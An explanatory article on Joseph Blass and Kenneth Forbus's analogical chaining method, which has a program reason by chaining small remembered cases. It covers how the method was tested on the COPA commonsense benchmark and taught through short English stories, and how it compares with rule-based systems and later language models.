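# Analogical chaining: Joseph Blass and Kenneth Forbus on teaching machines common sense and social norms by example

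## What is analogical chaining, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Analogical chaining is a method of commonsense reasoning for computers, which Joseph Blass and Kenneth Forbus of Northwestern University published in 2016 and 2017. A program explains or predicts a situation by finding a similar case in its memory, carrying facts over from that case into its description of the situation, and searching memory again with the enlarged description. Each round can build on the conclusions of earlier rounds, much as a conventional reasoning program feeds the conclusion of one rule into the next.

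In their 2016 conference paper *Modeling Commonsense Reasoning via Analogical Chaining*, Blass and Forbus introduce the problem with an example. One person throws a crumpled piece of paper, about the size of an egg, at another person's head. In a second version the object is an actual egg, and in a third it is a small white stone of the same size. Most people would immediately and effortlessly take the paper ball as play, the egg as hostile though probably not very harmful, and the stone as a serious attack. Commonsense reasoning means making inferences like these, which come naturally to people, about the everyday world.

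The traditional way to give a computer this ability, called first-principles reasoning, is to write down general rules, or axioms, and let the program derive conclusions from them. For the three throws, a rule that hard objects hurt would be a start, but a stone tossed gently to a friend does no harm, and neither does one that hits a helmet. Each exception needs its own rule, and some of those rules will have exceptions too. Blass and Forbus say this approach is difficult because people cannot completely and accurately describe how they reason, and because the theories they do write down have gaps and unintended consequences. Forbus, Hinrichs and colleagues look back on the work in *Analogies versus Rules in Cognitive Architecture* (2020). They value the axiomatic approach but object that it omits experience, the remembered episodes that people often reason from.

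Blass and Forbus proposed reasoning directly from remembered episodes. Someone with no theory of how much damage a flying object does may still remember a stone that drew blood, and that memory is enough to make another throw look dangerous. A remembered case can also supply several connected conclusions in one step, whereas a rule supplies only its own. Blass and Forbus concede that a conclusion based on resemblance may be wrong, unlike one validly deduced from true axioms.

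### The authors and their papers

Forbus is a computer scientist who has been building programs that model human analogy since the 1980s, many of them with the psychologist Dedre Gentner. Blass came to Northwestern for what was meant to be a one-year master's degree, stayed on as Forbus's doctoral student, and then entered the university's combined program in law and computer science. *Legal, Ethical, Customizable Artificial Intelligence*, his 2018 student paper, lists his affiliation as both the engineering and law schools and describes research on teaching machines ethics and law by example. He finished in June 2023. By then he was working on court cases. In *Extracting and Applying Legal Rules from Precedent Cases*, Blass (2023) used the same analogy programs to learn legal principles from Illinois cases about intentional torts, which are deliberate wrongs against a person or their property.

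The work on chaining falls in the years before the law degree took over. In order, the papers are these:

- Blass and Forbus (2015), in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, worked on MoralDM, the Northwestern group's program for moral dilemmas, and showed that it did better with merged cases than with single ones.
- Blass (2016), in *Interactive Learning and Analogical Chaining for Moral and Commonsense Reasoning*, a two-page doctoral proposal, put forward "repeated analogical chaining" as the common sense that a machine would need before it could learn a person's moral norms.
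- *Modeling Commonsense Reasoning via Analogical Chaining*, later in 2016, defined the small cases that the method uses and described the first working program.
- Blass and Forbus (2016), in *Natural Language Instruction for Analogical Reasoning*, a workshop paper, let a person add cases by typing stories of one to three sentences.
- Blass and Forbus (2017), in *Analogical Chaining with Natural Language Instruction for Commonsense Reasoning*, brought the chaining and the teaching together and took up the problem of controlling the reasoning.
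- Blass, Rabkina and Forbus (2017), in *Towards a Domain-independent Method for Evaluating and Scoring Analogical Inferences*, added a number to each inference to express how far the program should trust it.

Work on common sense followed work on moral reasoning because, according to the proposal, a system that judges whether an act was wrong has to know that throwing a rock at someone differs from throwing a foam ball.

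### The programs underneath

Analogical chaining is mostly a new way of using programs that the Northwestern group already had. Blass and colleagues illustrate one of these programs with three dogs: a Golden Retriever, a yellow Labrador and a Dalmatian. With a few invented details, the same dogs can illustrate the other programs.

A case is a stored description of a situation, written as facts that relate people, things and events. Suppose the Labrador has a bone, a postman walks toward the bone, and the dog growls at him. As a case, this might read:

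```
has(labrador, bone)
approaches(postman, bone)
growls-at(labrador, postman)
causes(approaches(postman, bone), growls-at(labrador, postman))
```

The last line relates two other facts to each other. Such higher-order relations are important in Gentner's 1983 structure-mapping theory, which holds that people draw an analogy by aligning the relations in two descriptions, not merely by counting the features they share. A Dalmatian that growls at a neighbour resembles the Labrador in the relevant way, whatever its colour.

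Psychological evidence suggests that analogy can be as quick and unnoticed as common sense seems to be. Forbus and Hinrichs, in *Analogy and Qualitative Representations in the Companion Cognitive Architecture*, cite an experiment by Day and Gentner in which an earlier story pushed readers toward one interpretation of a later one, though the readers were sure it had not influenced them. This makes analogy a plausible mechanism for snap judgements, but it does not establish that people judge the three throws this way.

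The Structure-Mapping Engine (SME) turns the theory into a program. It takes two cases, a *base* about which more is known and a *target* to reason about. Let the base be the story of the Labrador and the target a single fact, that the Dalmatian growls at a neighbour. SME returns up to three mappings between them, and each mapping has the following parts:

- *Correspondences* pair up the items: Labrador with Dalmatian, postman with neighbour, one growl with the other.
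- *Candidate inferences* are facts carried over from the base to fill out the target. Here they would be that the neighbour approached a bone, that the Dalmatian had it, and that the approach caused the growl. The target contains no bone, so SME assumes "something like" the one in the base. This is a hypothesized entity (the papers say "skolem").
- A *score* measures the structural quality of the match. It takes no account of whether the inferences are useful or true.

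*Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling* (Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues, 2017) sets out the constraints that a mapping must satisfy. Each item in one case may correspond to at most one item in the other. If two facts correspond, their parts must too, so if SME matches two growls, it must also match the growlers. Relations normally match only identical relations, so growling cannot match approaching. Within these limits, SME prefers connected systems of relations to scattered matches, a preference Gentner calls systematicity.

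SME works from the bottom up. It first proposes every local match it can find, including matches that contradict one another, and then groups compatible ones into clusters. A matching fact passes some of its score down to the parts it relates, so deep, connected structure counts for more than isolated overlap. SME then starts from the highest-scoring cluster and adds others that fit. It discards any finished mapping that scores more than 20 percent below the best. For descriptions of *n* items, the running time grows at worst in proportion to *n*² log *n*, which is slow enough for cases far larger than the story of the bone.

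A candidate inference is only a guess. The neighbour may have stepped on the Dalmatian's tail. Gentner and Forbus (2025) observe that people may work hard to test an inference when the analogy behind it is good, and that many scientific experiments begin this way.

Running SME on every case in a large memory would take too long, so MAC/FAC (short for "many are called but few are chosen") selects which cases to compare. Its MAC stage reduces each case to a content vector, a list of numbers that reflects how often each kind of relation or attribute occurs but not who did what to whom. It compares a new situation *p* with a stored case *c* by computing the dot product of their vectors, Σ *pᵢcᵢ*, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same vector, so the MAC stage cannot distinguish them. The FAC stage then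 runs SME on the best case and up to two others with close scores. SME can distinguish the two sentences because it has to pair the biters with each other, and one is a dog and the other a man.

Because this first pass is coarse, MAC/FAC can miss a case that is highly relevant but looks very different, as Blass and Forbus acknowledge. MAC can discard the case before SME examines the deeper likeness.

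The remaining analogy program, SAGE (the Sequential Analogical Generalization Engine), merges similar cases into a generalization and records how often each fact occurred. In the example Blass and colleagues give, all three dogs have four legs, so the generalization gives that fact a probability of 1.0. Two of the three have yellow fur, so that fact gets about 0.67. Adding a black dog that has lost a leg changes the figures to 0.75 and 0.5. The rule "every dog has four legs" would now be false, but the generalization only gives the fact a lower probability. SAGE drops facts whose probability falls below a set threshold, and it leaves a new case unmerged if nothing in memory is similar enough. The generalization refers to an abstract dog instead of the particular ones, but it has no variables like those in logical rules, and a program applies it by analogy, as it would any other case.

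SAGE is more a part of the theory of analogical chaining than of the early experiments. Blass and Forbus suppose that people form their common sense from many experiences in roughly the way SAGE does, but in the first 2016 study they had not yet tried to learn the cases that way. They removed some overly specific facts by hand, reasoning that generalization would eventually have removed them.

All these programs need a shared vocabulary, since SME can match two growls only if both cases use the same term for growling. Blass and Forbus took theirs from Cyc, Douglas Lenat's long-running project to write down common knowledge in formal logic. The part they used in the first study contained over 110,000 concepts, 32,000 relations and 3.8 million facts. Cyc is the best-known axiom project in the field, and analogical chaining was meant to do without axioms, so the 2016 chaining program used Cyc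 for its terms and did no first-principles reasoning. Using Cyc saved a lot of work and made it harder for the researchers to tailor the representations, even unwittingly, to the answers they hoped to get.

Cyc divides its knowledge into contexts, called microtheories, which can inherit facts from one another. One might describe present-day Chicago and another the city during the Great Fire. The two contradict each other, but a program that reasons inside only one of them never encounters the conflict. The Northwestern group stores each case as its own context. Analogical chaining puts candidate inferences in another context to keep guesses separate from the facts of the situation.

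Analogical chaining runs inside the Companion cognitive architecture, the group's general framework for building a mind-like system out of cooperating parts. Forbus and Hinrichs describe the aim as software that works with people over long periods as a collaborator rather than a tool. A Companion treats analogy as more basic than chaining rules, though it still uses rules for jobs such as checking constraints and drawing simple inferences. It also has a language system that reads simplified English, with roughly the grammar of an elementary-school reader. The system parses a sentence, chooses among the possible meanings of each word, works out which expressions refer to the same thing, and writes the result as facts in Cyc's vocabulary. Its designers restricted the grammar so they could concentrate on the range of ideas the system could represent.

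### Why the cases are small

Earlier programs that reasoned by analogy usually retrieved only one case. That works well when memory holds a case that covers the whole situation, but everyday situations rarely repeat that closely. Blass and Forbus therefore broke experience into what they call common sense units, small cases that each contain a few facts around one everyday inference. The unit for "mothers love their sons", for instance, records that one person is a mother, another is her son, she loves him, and she loves him because she is his mother. The units in the first study had between two and eight facts each.

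This makes a unit larger than a single fact and smaller than a *script*, the term that Roger Schank and Robert Abelson introduced in the 1970s for a stored sequence of typical events, such as a visit to a restaurant from the menu to the bill. A single fact has nothing attached to it that an analogy could carry over. A script has plenty, but the extra details make it harder to match to a new situation. If the Labrador's whole afternoon were stored as one case, it would include the rain, the garden gate, the postman's red bag and a parcel for the house next door. A Dalmatian growling indoors on a dry evening shares almost none of these details. In the MAC stage, the rain and the gate would make the case match other stories about wet gardens. A case with only the bone, the approach and the growl would fit any dog guarding any bone.

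But a case can also be too small. In their workshop paper, Blass and Forbus warn that a case made up mostly of common, abstract relations can seem to apply to nearly everything. For example, a case that recorded only that one event caused another would match much of memory but explain nothing. They took the idea of an intermediate size from Mark Finlayson and Patrick Winston, who argued in 2005 for a "Goldilocks" principle in analogical retrieval.

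The method has to chain because each unit holds about one inference, and most questions need more than one. In Blass's example, someone drops a brick on another person. The program uses one unit to infer that the person was hurt. A second unit becomes relevant only after the program adds that conclusion to its description of the situation, and the program uses this unit to infer that the person is now unhappy.

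Repeated analogy had a precedent in PRODIGY, a planning system for which Manuela Veloso and Jaime Carbonell developed derivational analogy. PRODIGY planned for a goal by adapting an earlier plan, then did the same for each subgoal. It stored each case with a record of the goals it had served and the reasoning behind it, and it also fell back on first-principles reasoning. A common sense unit has no such record, and a program can use it for a new purpose. The program can also use it in either direction, to predict the growl from the approach or to explain the growl by the approach.

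## How does a chain of analogies answer a commonsense question, and how well did it do?

Blass and Forbus tested analogical chaining on the Choice of Plausible Alternatives (COPA), a set of 1,000 questions that Melissa Roemmele, Cosmin Bejan and Andrew Gordon published in 2011. Each question gives a one-sentence premise and asks which of two other sentences is its more likely cause or result. One premise is "The egg splattered", and the possible causes are "I dropped it" and "I boiled it". Both answers are meant to be at least slightly plausible, so a program cannot simply reject an impossible one. Blass and Forbus took their questions from the half of COPA set aside for development, because publishing questions from the test half would have compromised the test.

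### The procedure

The program reads the premise into one context and each answer into a context of its own. It then works through these steps:

1. It uses the premise as a probe. MAC/FAC searches the library of common sense units for the closest match, and SME aligns the two.
2. If the search produces no mapping, the program searches again without the units that it has already used or rejected.
3. If there is a mapping, the program writes the candidate inferences into a separate inference context. It also records the category of each hypothesized entity, for example that some unknown object is a rock.
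4. If the unit added nothing new, the program suppresses it, to avoid retrieving it again in an endless loop. If the unit did add something, the program makes the rejected units available again, because one of them may now fit.
5. It compares each answer with the premise and the inferences taken together, and stops if one answer matches completely.
6. Otherwise it goes back to step 1, and the probe is now the premise plus everything inferred so far. It gives up when no unit has anything left to add.

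For the comparison in step 5, SME uses the answer *A* as the base and the premise *P* together with the inferences *I* as the target. The program divides the score of that match by the score *A* gets when SME matches it with itself:

score(*A*, *P* ∪ *I*) / score(*A*, *A*)

A ratio above 0.999 means that every fact in the answer exactly matches a fact in the program's reasoning, except for the labels of particular people and things. The program then chooses that answer.

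Under this stopping rule, the program picks the answer it reaches first, though COPA asks which answer is more plausible. Blass and Forbus found that on several questions it could also have reached the wrong answer, and chose the right one only because that took fewer steps. Fewer steps may be a fair sign of plausibility if the library reflects ordinary experience. But this library had only a few dozen units, written for the experiment, so the number of steps depends heavily on which units the researchers happened to write.

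### Question 461, step by step

Question 461 gives the premise "The mother called an ambulance" and asks whether the cause was that her son lost his cat or that he fell out of his bed. The program needed three units to reason from the ambulance call to the son's fall.

The first unit is "when a loved one is hurt, you call an ambulance". In it, a caller loves a person, something harms that person, and the love and the harm together cause the call. SME pairs the call in the unit with the call in the premise, and therefore the caller with the mother. The program infers that the mother called because someone she loves was hurt. This injured person is a hypothesized entity, since the premise mentions only the mother.

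The enlarged description contains a mother who loves someone, which matches the unit "mothers love their sons". From this the program infers that the injured person is her son. The unit explains love by kinship, but the program uses it in reverse, guessing the kinship from the love. The guess is weak because the library had similar units for daughters and nothing in the premise favours a son.

The last unit, "falling out of bed hurts", has no mother, telephone or ambulance in it, so it becomes relevant only because the first analogy added an injury. SME matches the two injuries, and the program infers that the son was hurt when he fell out of bed.

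Along the way, the program made other guesses about the injury, including that a rock had hit the person, which is reasonable, and that a loud concert had hurt the person's ears. The library contained material about concerts because another test question was about ringing ears.

The program inferred that the son fell out of a bed, but at first it did not match this inference to the right answer. In "her son fell out of his bed", the language system turned "her" into a fact that the mother possesses the son, and "his" into a fact that some male possesses the bed, without linking that male to the son. The unit about mothers expressed the family relation with a different fact and contained no possession facts. The possession facts in the answer therefore had no counterparts, and the ratio fell short of 0.999. When Blass and Forbus removed the possession facts, the program chose the right answer.

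The mistake shows how strict the test of success is. The program can have the right explanation and still miss the answer because the language system expressed a minor detail differently. A lower threshold would allow for such differences, but it would also let the program accept an answer it had only partly inferred.

### The first test

Question 461 was one of seven in the first test, in 2016. Six were about violent impacts, broadly defined to include a loud noise striking the ears, and the seventh was about a boiling teapot. Blass and Forbus chose the questions for their simple language and because several relied on the same piece of knowledge, that a violent impact harms whatever it hits.

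The library had 32 units. Most were about the questions' topics, including some that supported the wrong answers. Others were distractors, such as one about how a system with a faulty part may malfunction.

The program correctly answered six of the seven questions, all except question 461, from the language system's unedited reading of them. Each question took two or three analogies, so a program limited to a single retrieval would have failed on all of them. Five of the six correct answers used the same unit about violent impacts. As Blass and Forbus argue, this is evidence that one unit can serve in different situations, though only on a small scale.

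The program read the questions without help, but the researchers edited the units. For 19 of the 32, they mainly changed the causal links. The other 13 needed heavier changes, mostly because some of the words were missing from the language system's vocabulary.

From the sentence about calling an ambulance for a loved one, the language system had produced a causal link in which the love alone caused the call. In one of their causal edits, Blass and Forbus changed the link so that the love and the harm together caused the call. Without that edit, the first analogy in question 461 could not have carried over harm as part of the cause, and the chain would have lost its connection to the fall. Blass and Forbus also added the concept of a violent impact to the system and marked events in several units with it. Most of the correct answers depended on that concept.

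Blass and Forbus also had the program filter out the phrase that says whether a question asks for a cause or a result, because in most COPA questions only one answer is plausible either way. This causes no problem in the egg question. But if a question asked for the cause of a boy's black eye, and the answers were that a bully punched him and that he put ice on it, the program could choose the ice.

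The researchers picked the questions, wrote units to fit them and corrected those units by hand, whereas accuracy is usually measured by fixing the library first and then testing it on questions its writers have not seen. The test also had only seven questions, and someone flipping a coin would get six or more right about one time in sixteen. It does show that a chain of small cases can connect a premise to an answer two or three steps away, even with some misleading cases in memory. Blass and Forbus suspected that most COPA questions could be answered within three steps, but they left testing this to later work.

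### How far to trust an inference

In the first version, all the guesses about a question went into one inference context. The program kept both the rock and the fall out of bed as explanations of the same injury and had no measure of which was better. In their workshop paper, Blass and Forbus illustrate the problem with the example of a hungry person. If one stored story suggests that she bought a pizza and another suggests a hot dog, it is unclear whether the two guesses should share a context, and where the program should put the conclusion that she is no longer hungry, which follows from either.

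Blass and colleagues addressed part of this in 2017 by giving each inference a number between 0 and 1. The program first checks whether it can reject the inference outright. If it already knows that Fluffy is a dog, for instance, it rejects the inference that Fluffy is a cat, because Cyc marks the two categories as exclusive. If an analogical inference survives, the program scores it with this formula:

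confidence = match score × base trust × *P*(*t*₁) × *P*(*t*₂) × …

The match score measures how much the two cases overlap. By default, it is the average of the share of the stored case that the mapping covers and the share of the new situation that it covers. Base trust is 0.7 for a single stored case. For a generalization made by SAGE, it is the product of the probabilities of the generalization's facts that support the inference. Each *P*(*t*) is the confidence of a fact that the inference depends on in the current situation. Facts given in the question have a confidence of 1, and facts inferred earlier have the score the program gave them.

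Blass and colleagues chose multiplication so that an inference that relies on many uncertain facts would score lower than one that relies on few. Their argument requires that each fact can be wrong independently of the others. But facts from a single analogy are often either all right or all wrong, and multiplying their scores then counts the same doubt several times.

They tried the formula on 11 COPA questions, chosen because they required chaining, with a library of about 50 cases. On eight of them, the program reached the correct answer without exploring any dead ends. On all 11, inferences further along a chain had lower scores than the ones they built on. The formula guarantees this, because with a base trust of 0.7 and a match score of at most 1, an inference cannot score more than 0.7 times any earlier inference it depends on. It matters more whether the scores separate good inferences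 from bad ones at the same stage, and the two examples that Blass and colleagues describe in detail conflict on this.

In the first, the egg had splattered. The program began with two rival explanations and pursued them in separate contexts:

- An unknown violent impact broke the egg, with a confidence of 0.01. To explain the impact, the program then guessed that a rock had hit the egg, with a confidence of 0.000002.
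- The egg hit the floor, with a confidence of 0.0004. To explain that, the program guessed that someone had dropped the egg, with a confidence of 0.00002.

The correct explanation began with the lower score but ended up scoring ten times higher than the dead end, because being dropped matched an egg on the floor much better than being hit by a rock matched an unknown impact. A program that abandoned the weaker explanation after one step would have missed the correct answer.

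The other premise is that a truck crashed into a motorcycle on a bridge, and the question is whether the motorcyclist died or the bridge collapsed. The language system had produced several facts about the crash but only one about the motorcycle and none about a rider. The program therefore retrieved cases about crashing in general. The first was about an airplane, so it guessed that an airplane had malfunctioned. It then retrieved a story about a child who fell out of bed and crashed onto the floor, and guessed that the truck had fallen out of bed. Only after two more guesses, about the airplane and the motorcycle losing power, did it conclude that the motorcyclist had died. These were the scores:

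| Inference | Confidence |
|---|---|
| The motorcycle lost power | 0.012 |
| The truck fell out of bed | 0.00009 |
| An airplane malfunctioned | 0.00008 |
| The motorcyclist died (correct) | 0.00002 |
| The airplane lost power | 0.000001 |

The correct inference scored lower than all but one of the dead ends. The program still answered correctly because it stops once it has fully inferred an answer, regardless of confidence. If it had used the scores to decide which ideas to pursue, they would have led it away from the answer.

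The program's first mistake was to assume there was an airplane, and it then kept reasoning about that airplane. The guess about the bed came from another match, between the truck and the child, because both were the moving object in a crash. Relations that general occur in many cases. In the 2016 test, Blass and Forbus had required some things to match only things of the same category, so an ambulance could match only another ambulance. A similar restriction on the child would have kept the truck from matching it.

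The scores are also far too low to read as probabilities. A score of 0.00002 would mean that a splattered egg had one chance in 50,000 of having been dropped. The match score is the main reason they are so low. In the overall range that Blass and colleagues report, inferences based on question facts alone have a confidence of at most 0.02, which implies a match score of only about 0.03 with a base trust of 0.7. The overlap is small when two cases differ greatly in size or the mapping leaves much of them out, even if the matching part is exactly what is relevant. The researchers also considered the scores too low and suggested using whichever measure of overlap was highest.

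The second test reused the egg and motorcycle questions from the seven asked in 2016, so its sample was not entirely new. It also measured how the scores behaved, so it does not show how often the program would correctly answer questions that nobody had selected for it.

### Chaining beside methods that learn from text

When Blass and Forbus ran their first test, they knew of three other systems tested on COPA, where guessing would give 50 percent. All three relied on text statistics. Andrew Gordon and colleagues measured how often words in the premise occurred near words in each answer across millions of personal stories, and reached 65.4 percent. Travis Goodwin and colleagues got 63.4 percent with similar techniques. Zhiyi Luo and colleagues extracted pairs of causes and effects from a large collection of text and reached 70.2 percent. Unlike analogical chaining, all three systems could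 attempt the whole test.

Blass and Forbus concluded that text-based techniques have upper limits, and gave this as a reason to investigate conceptual representations like theirs. As evidence, they noted that Gordon's system had improved only slightly when its collection grew from one million stories to ten million, and that Goodwin's had gained little from extra components. They also argued that writers leave much common knowledge unstated. However, they extended their conclusion to learning from text in general, although the evidence was about counting words and extracting causal phrases.

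That conclusion was wrong for COPA. RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in missing words in text, reached 87.7 percent in 2019 after further training on COPA's 500 development questions. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores for two larger models, 93.7 percent for Meta's LLaMA 3 and 99.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, without examples or special prompting. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) cites an earlier result of 99.6 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4 on the English questions in a multilingual version of the test.

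COPA has flaws that make high scores easier to get. Kavumba and colleagues (2019), who reported the RoBERTa figure in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, also trained the model on the answers alone, without the premises. It should have done no better than chance, but it scored 59.6 percent. Some common words were clues to the correct answer. When only one of the two answers contained the word "a", that answer was correct 57.5 percent of the time.

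To remove these cues, Kavumba and colleagues wrote a second premise for each development question that made the originally wrong answer correct. RoBERTa trained on the balanced set scored 89.0 percent on the test questions, and the same on those where the word cues had been no help. So word cues explain little of RoBERTa's lead over the older systems.

Memorization is harder to rule out. COPA has been public since 2011, and Chi and colleagues think its text was probably in the training data of the models they tested. They created new questions from news articles published after that data ended, and Claude 3 Opus fell to 75.8 percent on the easier set and 69.2 percent on the harder one. They interpret the drop as a sign that the models mostly recall causal knowledge rather than reason their way to it. But part of the drop may reflect harder questions. An older language model wrote the new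 ones about news events, and for the harder set it also invented false causes and effects as wrong answers. The four models' training data ended between 2021 and 2023, so the results do not establish a limit for later models.

Models show a different weakness when they have to judge how likely something is. For *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026) took 105 COPA questions about results and paired each premise with each of its two possible outcomes, making 210 pairs. Between 25 and 30 people rated the likelihood of each outcome from 0 to 100, and eight models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, rated each one 30 times. The models largely agreed with people about outcomes that people found very likely or very unlikely. They agreed much less about the cases in between, where they tended to avoid middling ratings. Their ratings also almost never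 varied as much as people's did.

COPA's forced choice hides this difference because a model only has to rank the better answer first. The 2017 confidence formula was also meant to grade plausibility, and the Northwestern program did badly at that too, giving scores of at most a few hundredths to inferences most people would find obvious.

In 2020 Forbus and colleagues still suspected that models of language were too imprecise to cover the range of human common sense. They judged that the Companion had done reasonably well on a subset of COPA, but the limits of its language system had kept them from running it on the whole test. Analogical chaining therefore has no overall score to compare with the 2016 score of 70.2 percent or the 99 percent that later language models reached.

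## What does teaching by short stories gain over writing rules?

For the first test of analogical chaining, the researchers corrected all 32 common sense units by hand. This is slow and takes training in formal representation, so a library big enough for everyday reasoning would be very hard to build that way. In their workshop paper later in 2016, Blass and Forbus let a person add units by typing them in English.

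### How a person teaches the program

The program starts on a COPA question as before, retrieving one unit after another. If it runs out of useful units before it reaches an answer, it now prompts the user for a microstory instead of stopping. A microstory is one to three simple sentences that supply what is missing. The language system turns the story into facts, and the program adds them to its library as a new unit that it can retrieve immediately.

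Getting the words right is not enough. The language system had usually produced flat descriptions, in which few facts referred to other facts. SME works best on nested descriptions, where a relation such as causing links two whole facts. Blass and Forbus found two sentence patterns that gave them the nesting they needed:

- *Cause*. This causes *effect*.
- If *cause*, then *effect*.

In the first pattern, the language system takes "this" to refer to the whole of the previous sentence, so "causes" links one situation to another. The exact wording matters, as two ways of describing a bombed car show. In simplified notation, they come out like this:

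```
"George bombed a car. This creates the car's debris."
creates(bombing, debris)

"George bombed a car. This causes the car's debris to exist."
causes(bombs(george, car), exists(debris))
```

The more natural wording produces a fact about the debris, while the stilted wording produces a link between two situations. SME can follow that link from a bombing to its debris or from debris back to a bombing. The "if, then" pattern produces a similar causal link.

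With stories in these patterns, the program answered six COPA questions beyond the seven in the first test. The teacher knew each question and supplied whatever the program needed to answer it, so the six successes don't show how it would do on questions it hadn't been prepared for. They do show that it could turn typed English into working units, which had required hand correction in the first test. Blass and Forbus do not report how many other questions they tried to teach.

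### The election, the ship and the pulled hair

One of the six questions gives the premise "The politician lost the election" and asks whether he lost because he ran negative campaign ads or because no one voted for him. The library had nothing about elections or politicians, so the program could not take a first step. Its teacher gave it two stories. One was "A candidate has no votes. This causes the candidate to lose the election." The other was "No one votes for a candidate. This causes the candidate to have no votes."

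The program needed both stories to reason backward from the lost election to the lack of votes, and from there to no one having voted. The language system also had to recognise that "votes" is a verb near the start of the second story and a noun at the end. Both stories mention a candidate, while the question mentions a politician, which Cyc represents differently. SME could still align the two because they had the same relation to the votes and the election.

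The program chose the expected answer, but its teacher had taught it nothing about negative advertising. A story in which harsh ads put voters off would have let it reach the other answer, and real candidates seldom lose with no votes at all. The answers it rates as plausible depend on which stories people have given it.

Another weakness is that the program had no means of noticing an error in a story it was taught. In one example, the navy bombs a ship, and the program must decide whether the ship crashed into the pier or its debris sank into the ocean. The teacher supplied the story about George's car and another that reads "A ship has debris. This causes the debris to sink in the sea." The program could infer from the first story that the ship left debris, and from the second that the debris sank. But the second story is wrong, because a ship's having debris does not make the debris sink,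 and some debris floats. Blass and Forbus acknowledge the error and hold the teacher responsible for accuracy.

The last example concerns what makes a good lesson. A baby pulls its mother's hair, and the question is whether the baby burps or the mother grimaces as a result. A teacher could answer it with one story in which George pulls Tom's hair and Tom grimaces. Blass and Forbus instead told the program in one story that pulling Tom's hair hurts him, and in another that Mark grimaces because he is hurt.

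The two stories are more useful because other stories can connect to them. If the program also knows that falling out of bed hurts, it can predict that a child who falls out of bed will grimace, without being taught that. Ten stories about causes of pain and five about reactions to pain would cover fifty combinations, which would take fifty stories to teach directly. The saving depends on the program retrieving the right story at each step, and a longer chain gives it more chances to retrieve the wrong one.

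Rules combine in the same way, however. A rule writer would produce general statements like "pulling hair hurts" and "people who are hurt grimace." George, Tom and Mark are placeholders rather than people anyone remembers, and the teacher has already done the generalizing that, according to the theory, should come from experience.

### What the comparison with rules rests on

*Analogical Chaining with Natural Language Instruction for Commonsense Reasoning* (2017) combined analogical chaining with teaching by short stories. Its abstract argues that learning commonsense units from language makes the system easier to extend. It cites performance on COPA problems as evidence that the technique is useful but mentions no comparison with a rule system. According to Blass, this work also used SAGE to generalize the microstories.

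Neither the workshop paper nor the later papers on scoring inferences and on analogies versus rules tested a rule system on the same questions. The claimed advantages therefore rest on worked examples and argument, and some are better supported than others.

The examples best support the claim that analogy can work without a complete theory. Two stories were enough to answer the election question without a theory of politics, though two rules might have been enough as well. Stories and rules differ more when the stored knowledge almost fits the case. A rule about candidates will not apply to a politician unless something else in the system connects the two, whereas SME can align them directly, as it could George's car and the navy's ship. But accepting inexact matches also led the program to infer that a truck had fallen out of bed, and the papers include no measure of how often such matches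 help or mislead.

A case can also supply several conclusions at once. In the ambulance question, one unit introduced an injured person, the caller's love for that person and the harm that prompted the call. Companions would need several rules to produce the same conclusions, because its rules are Horn clauses, which can have many conditions but only one conclusion each. But more expressive logics allow a rule with several conclusions, and a typical microstory contains only one cause and one effect, so it can contribute little more than a single rule. Blass and Forbus gave up some of this advantage by making their cases small so that they would transfer easily.

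The third advantage is that one case can serve for both prediction and explanation. Forbus and colleagues explain that if the new situation maps onto the stored cause, the program carries over the effect as a prediction, as in deduction. If it maps onto the stored effect, the program carries over the cause as a possible explanation, which logicians call abduction. The program reasoned in both directions, backward from the lost election and forward from the pulled hair, although with different stories. Blass and Forbus acknowledge that rules can support abduction too, since a program that knows "P, therefore Q" and observes Q can guess that P happened. Analogy is convenient because it uses one matching process for both.

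Blass and Forbus also hope that "potentially any native speaker becomes a teacher for the system" and that crowds could supply the stories, but they report no trial with outside teachers. Their examples suggest that such a teacher would need practice, because "a ship has debris" and "causes the car's debris to exist" are phrases chosen to suit the parser. Rules can also be written in English. Genesis, a story-understanding system that Patrick Winston developed at MIT, accepted commonsense rules written in English templates and stored them as logical rules. If typing a sentence is easier than writing formal logic, much of that advantage comes from the language system, whether it produces a case or a rule.

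The claim with the least support is that analogy explores fewer fruitless branches. It is plausible because MAC/FAC returns at most a few cases at each step, while a Companion runs every rule relevant to a query. In 2020, Forbus and colleagues wrote that common sense units generate fewer possible explanations than logical axioms do, but they gave no counts. The nearest evidence is that the program answered most of the 2017 questions without reaching a dead end. But its library was small, so there were few dead ends to reach. A narrow search can also miss the case the program needs.

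### What cases cannot rule out

Stored cases show what can happen, because it has happened before, but they are much less useful for showing what cannot. Blass and colleagues raise this objection when discussing the truck that supposedly fell out of bed. A person rejects the idea because a truck does not fit in a bed. A library with no case of a truck falling out of bed does not show that the event is impossible, since the library also lacks many events that are rare but possible. For example, the researchers did not want a rule that airplanes can never be involved in car crashes, because such a crash is conceivable.

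Their remedy was to let analogy propose inferences and rules check them. Suppose an analogy suggests an inference *I*, and the program already knows a fact *A*. It can then use rules in these ways:

- If a rule says that *A* implies not-*I*, the program rejects *I*.
- If a rule says that *I* implies something the program knows to be false, it also rejects *I*.
- If a rule says that *A* implies *I*, it accepts *I* as confirmed.

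The program uses its rules only to check guesses it has already made by analogy, so it doesn't have to work out everything the rules imply. It can also tolerate gaps in the rules, because a guess that no rule settles keeps the score it got from the analogy. In the experiment, though, the program used only Cyc's axioms about mutually exclusive categories, out of the millions of axioms available. Those axioms cannot establish that a truck is too big for a bed.

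Within a year of the first chaining program, then, the researchers were bringing back some first-principles reasoning to restrain the analogies.

### Is an "if, then" story already a rule?

One of the two teaching patterns uses sentences such as "If someone pulls your hair, then you are hurt." Blass and Forbus acknowledge that this sentence expresses a rule, but point out that SME can treat its meaning as a case, which may then apply to a situation that only partly matches it.

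In their 2020 paper, Forbus and colleagues generalize this answer, drawing on earlier work by Forbus, Gentner and José Medina. They see specific examples and abstract rules as two ends of a continuum. SAGE moves knowledge along the continuum, and the program can apply that knowledge by analogy at any point along it.

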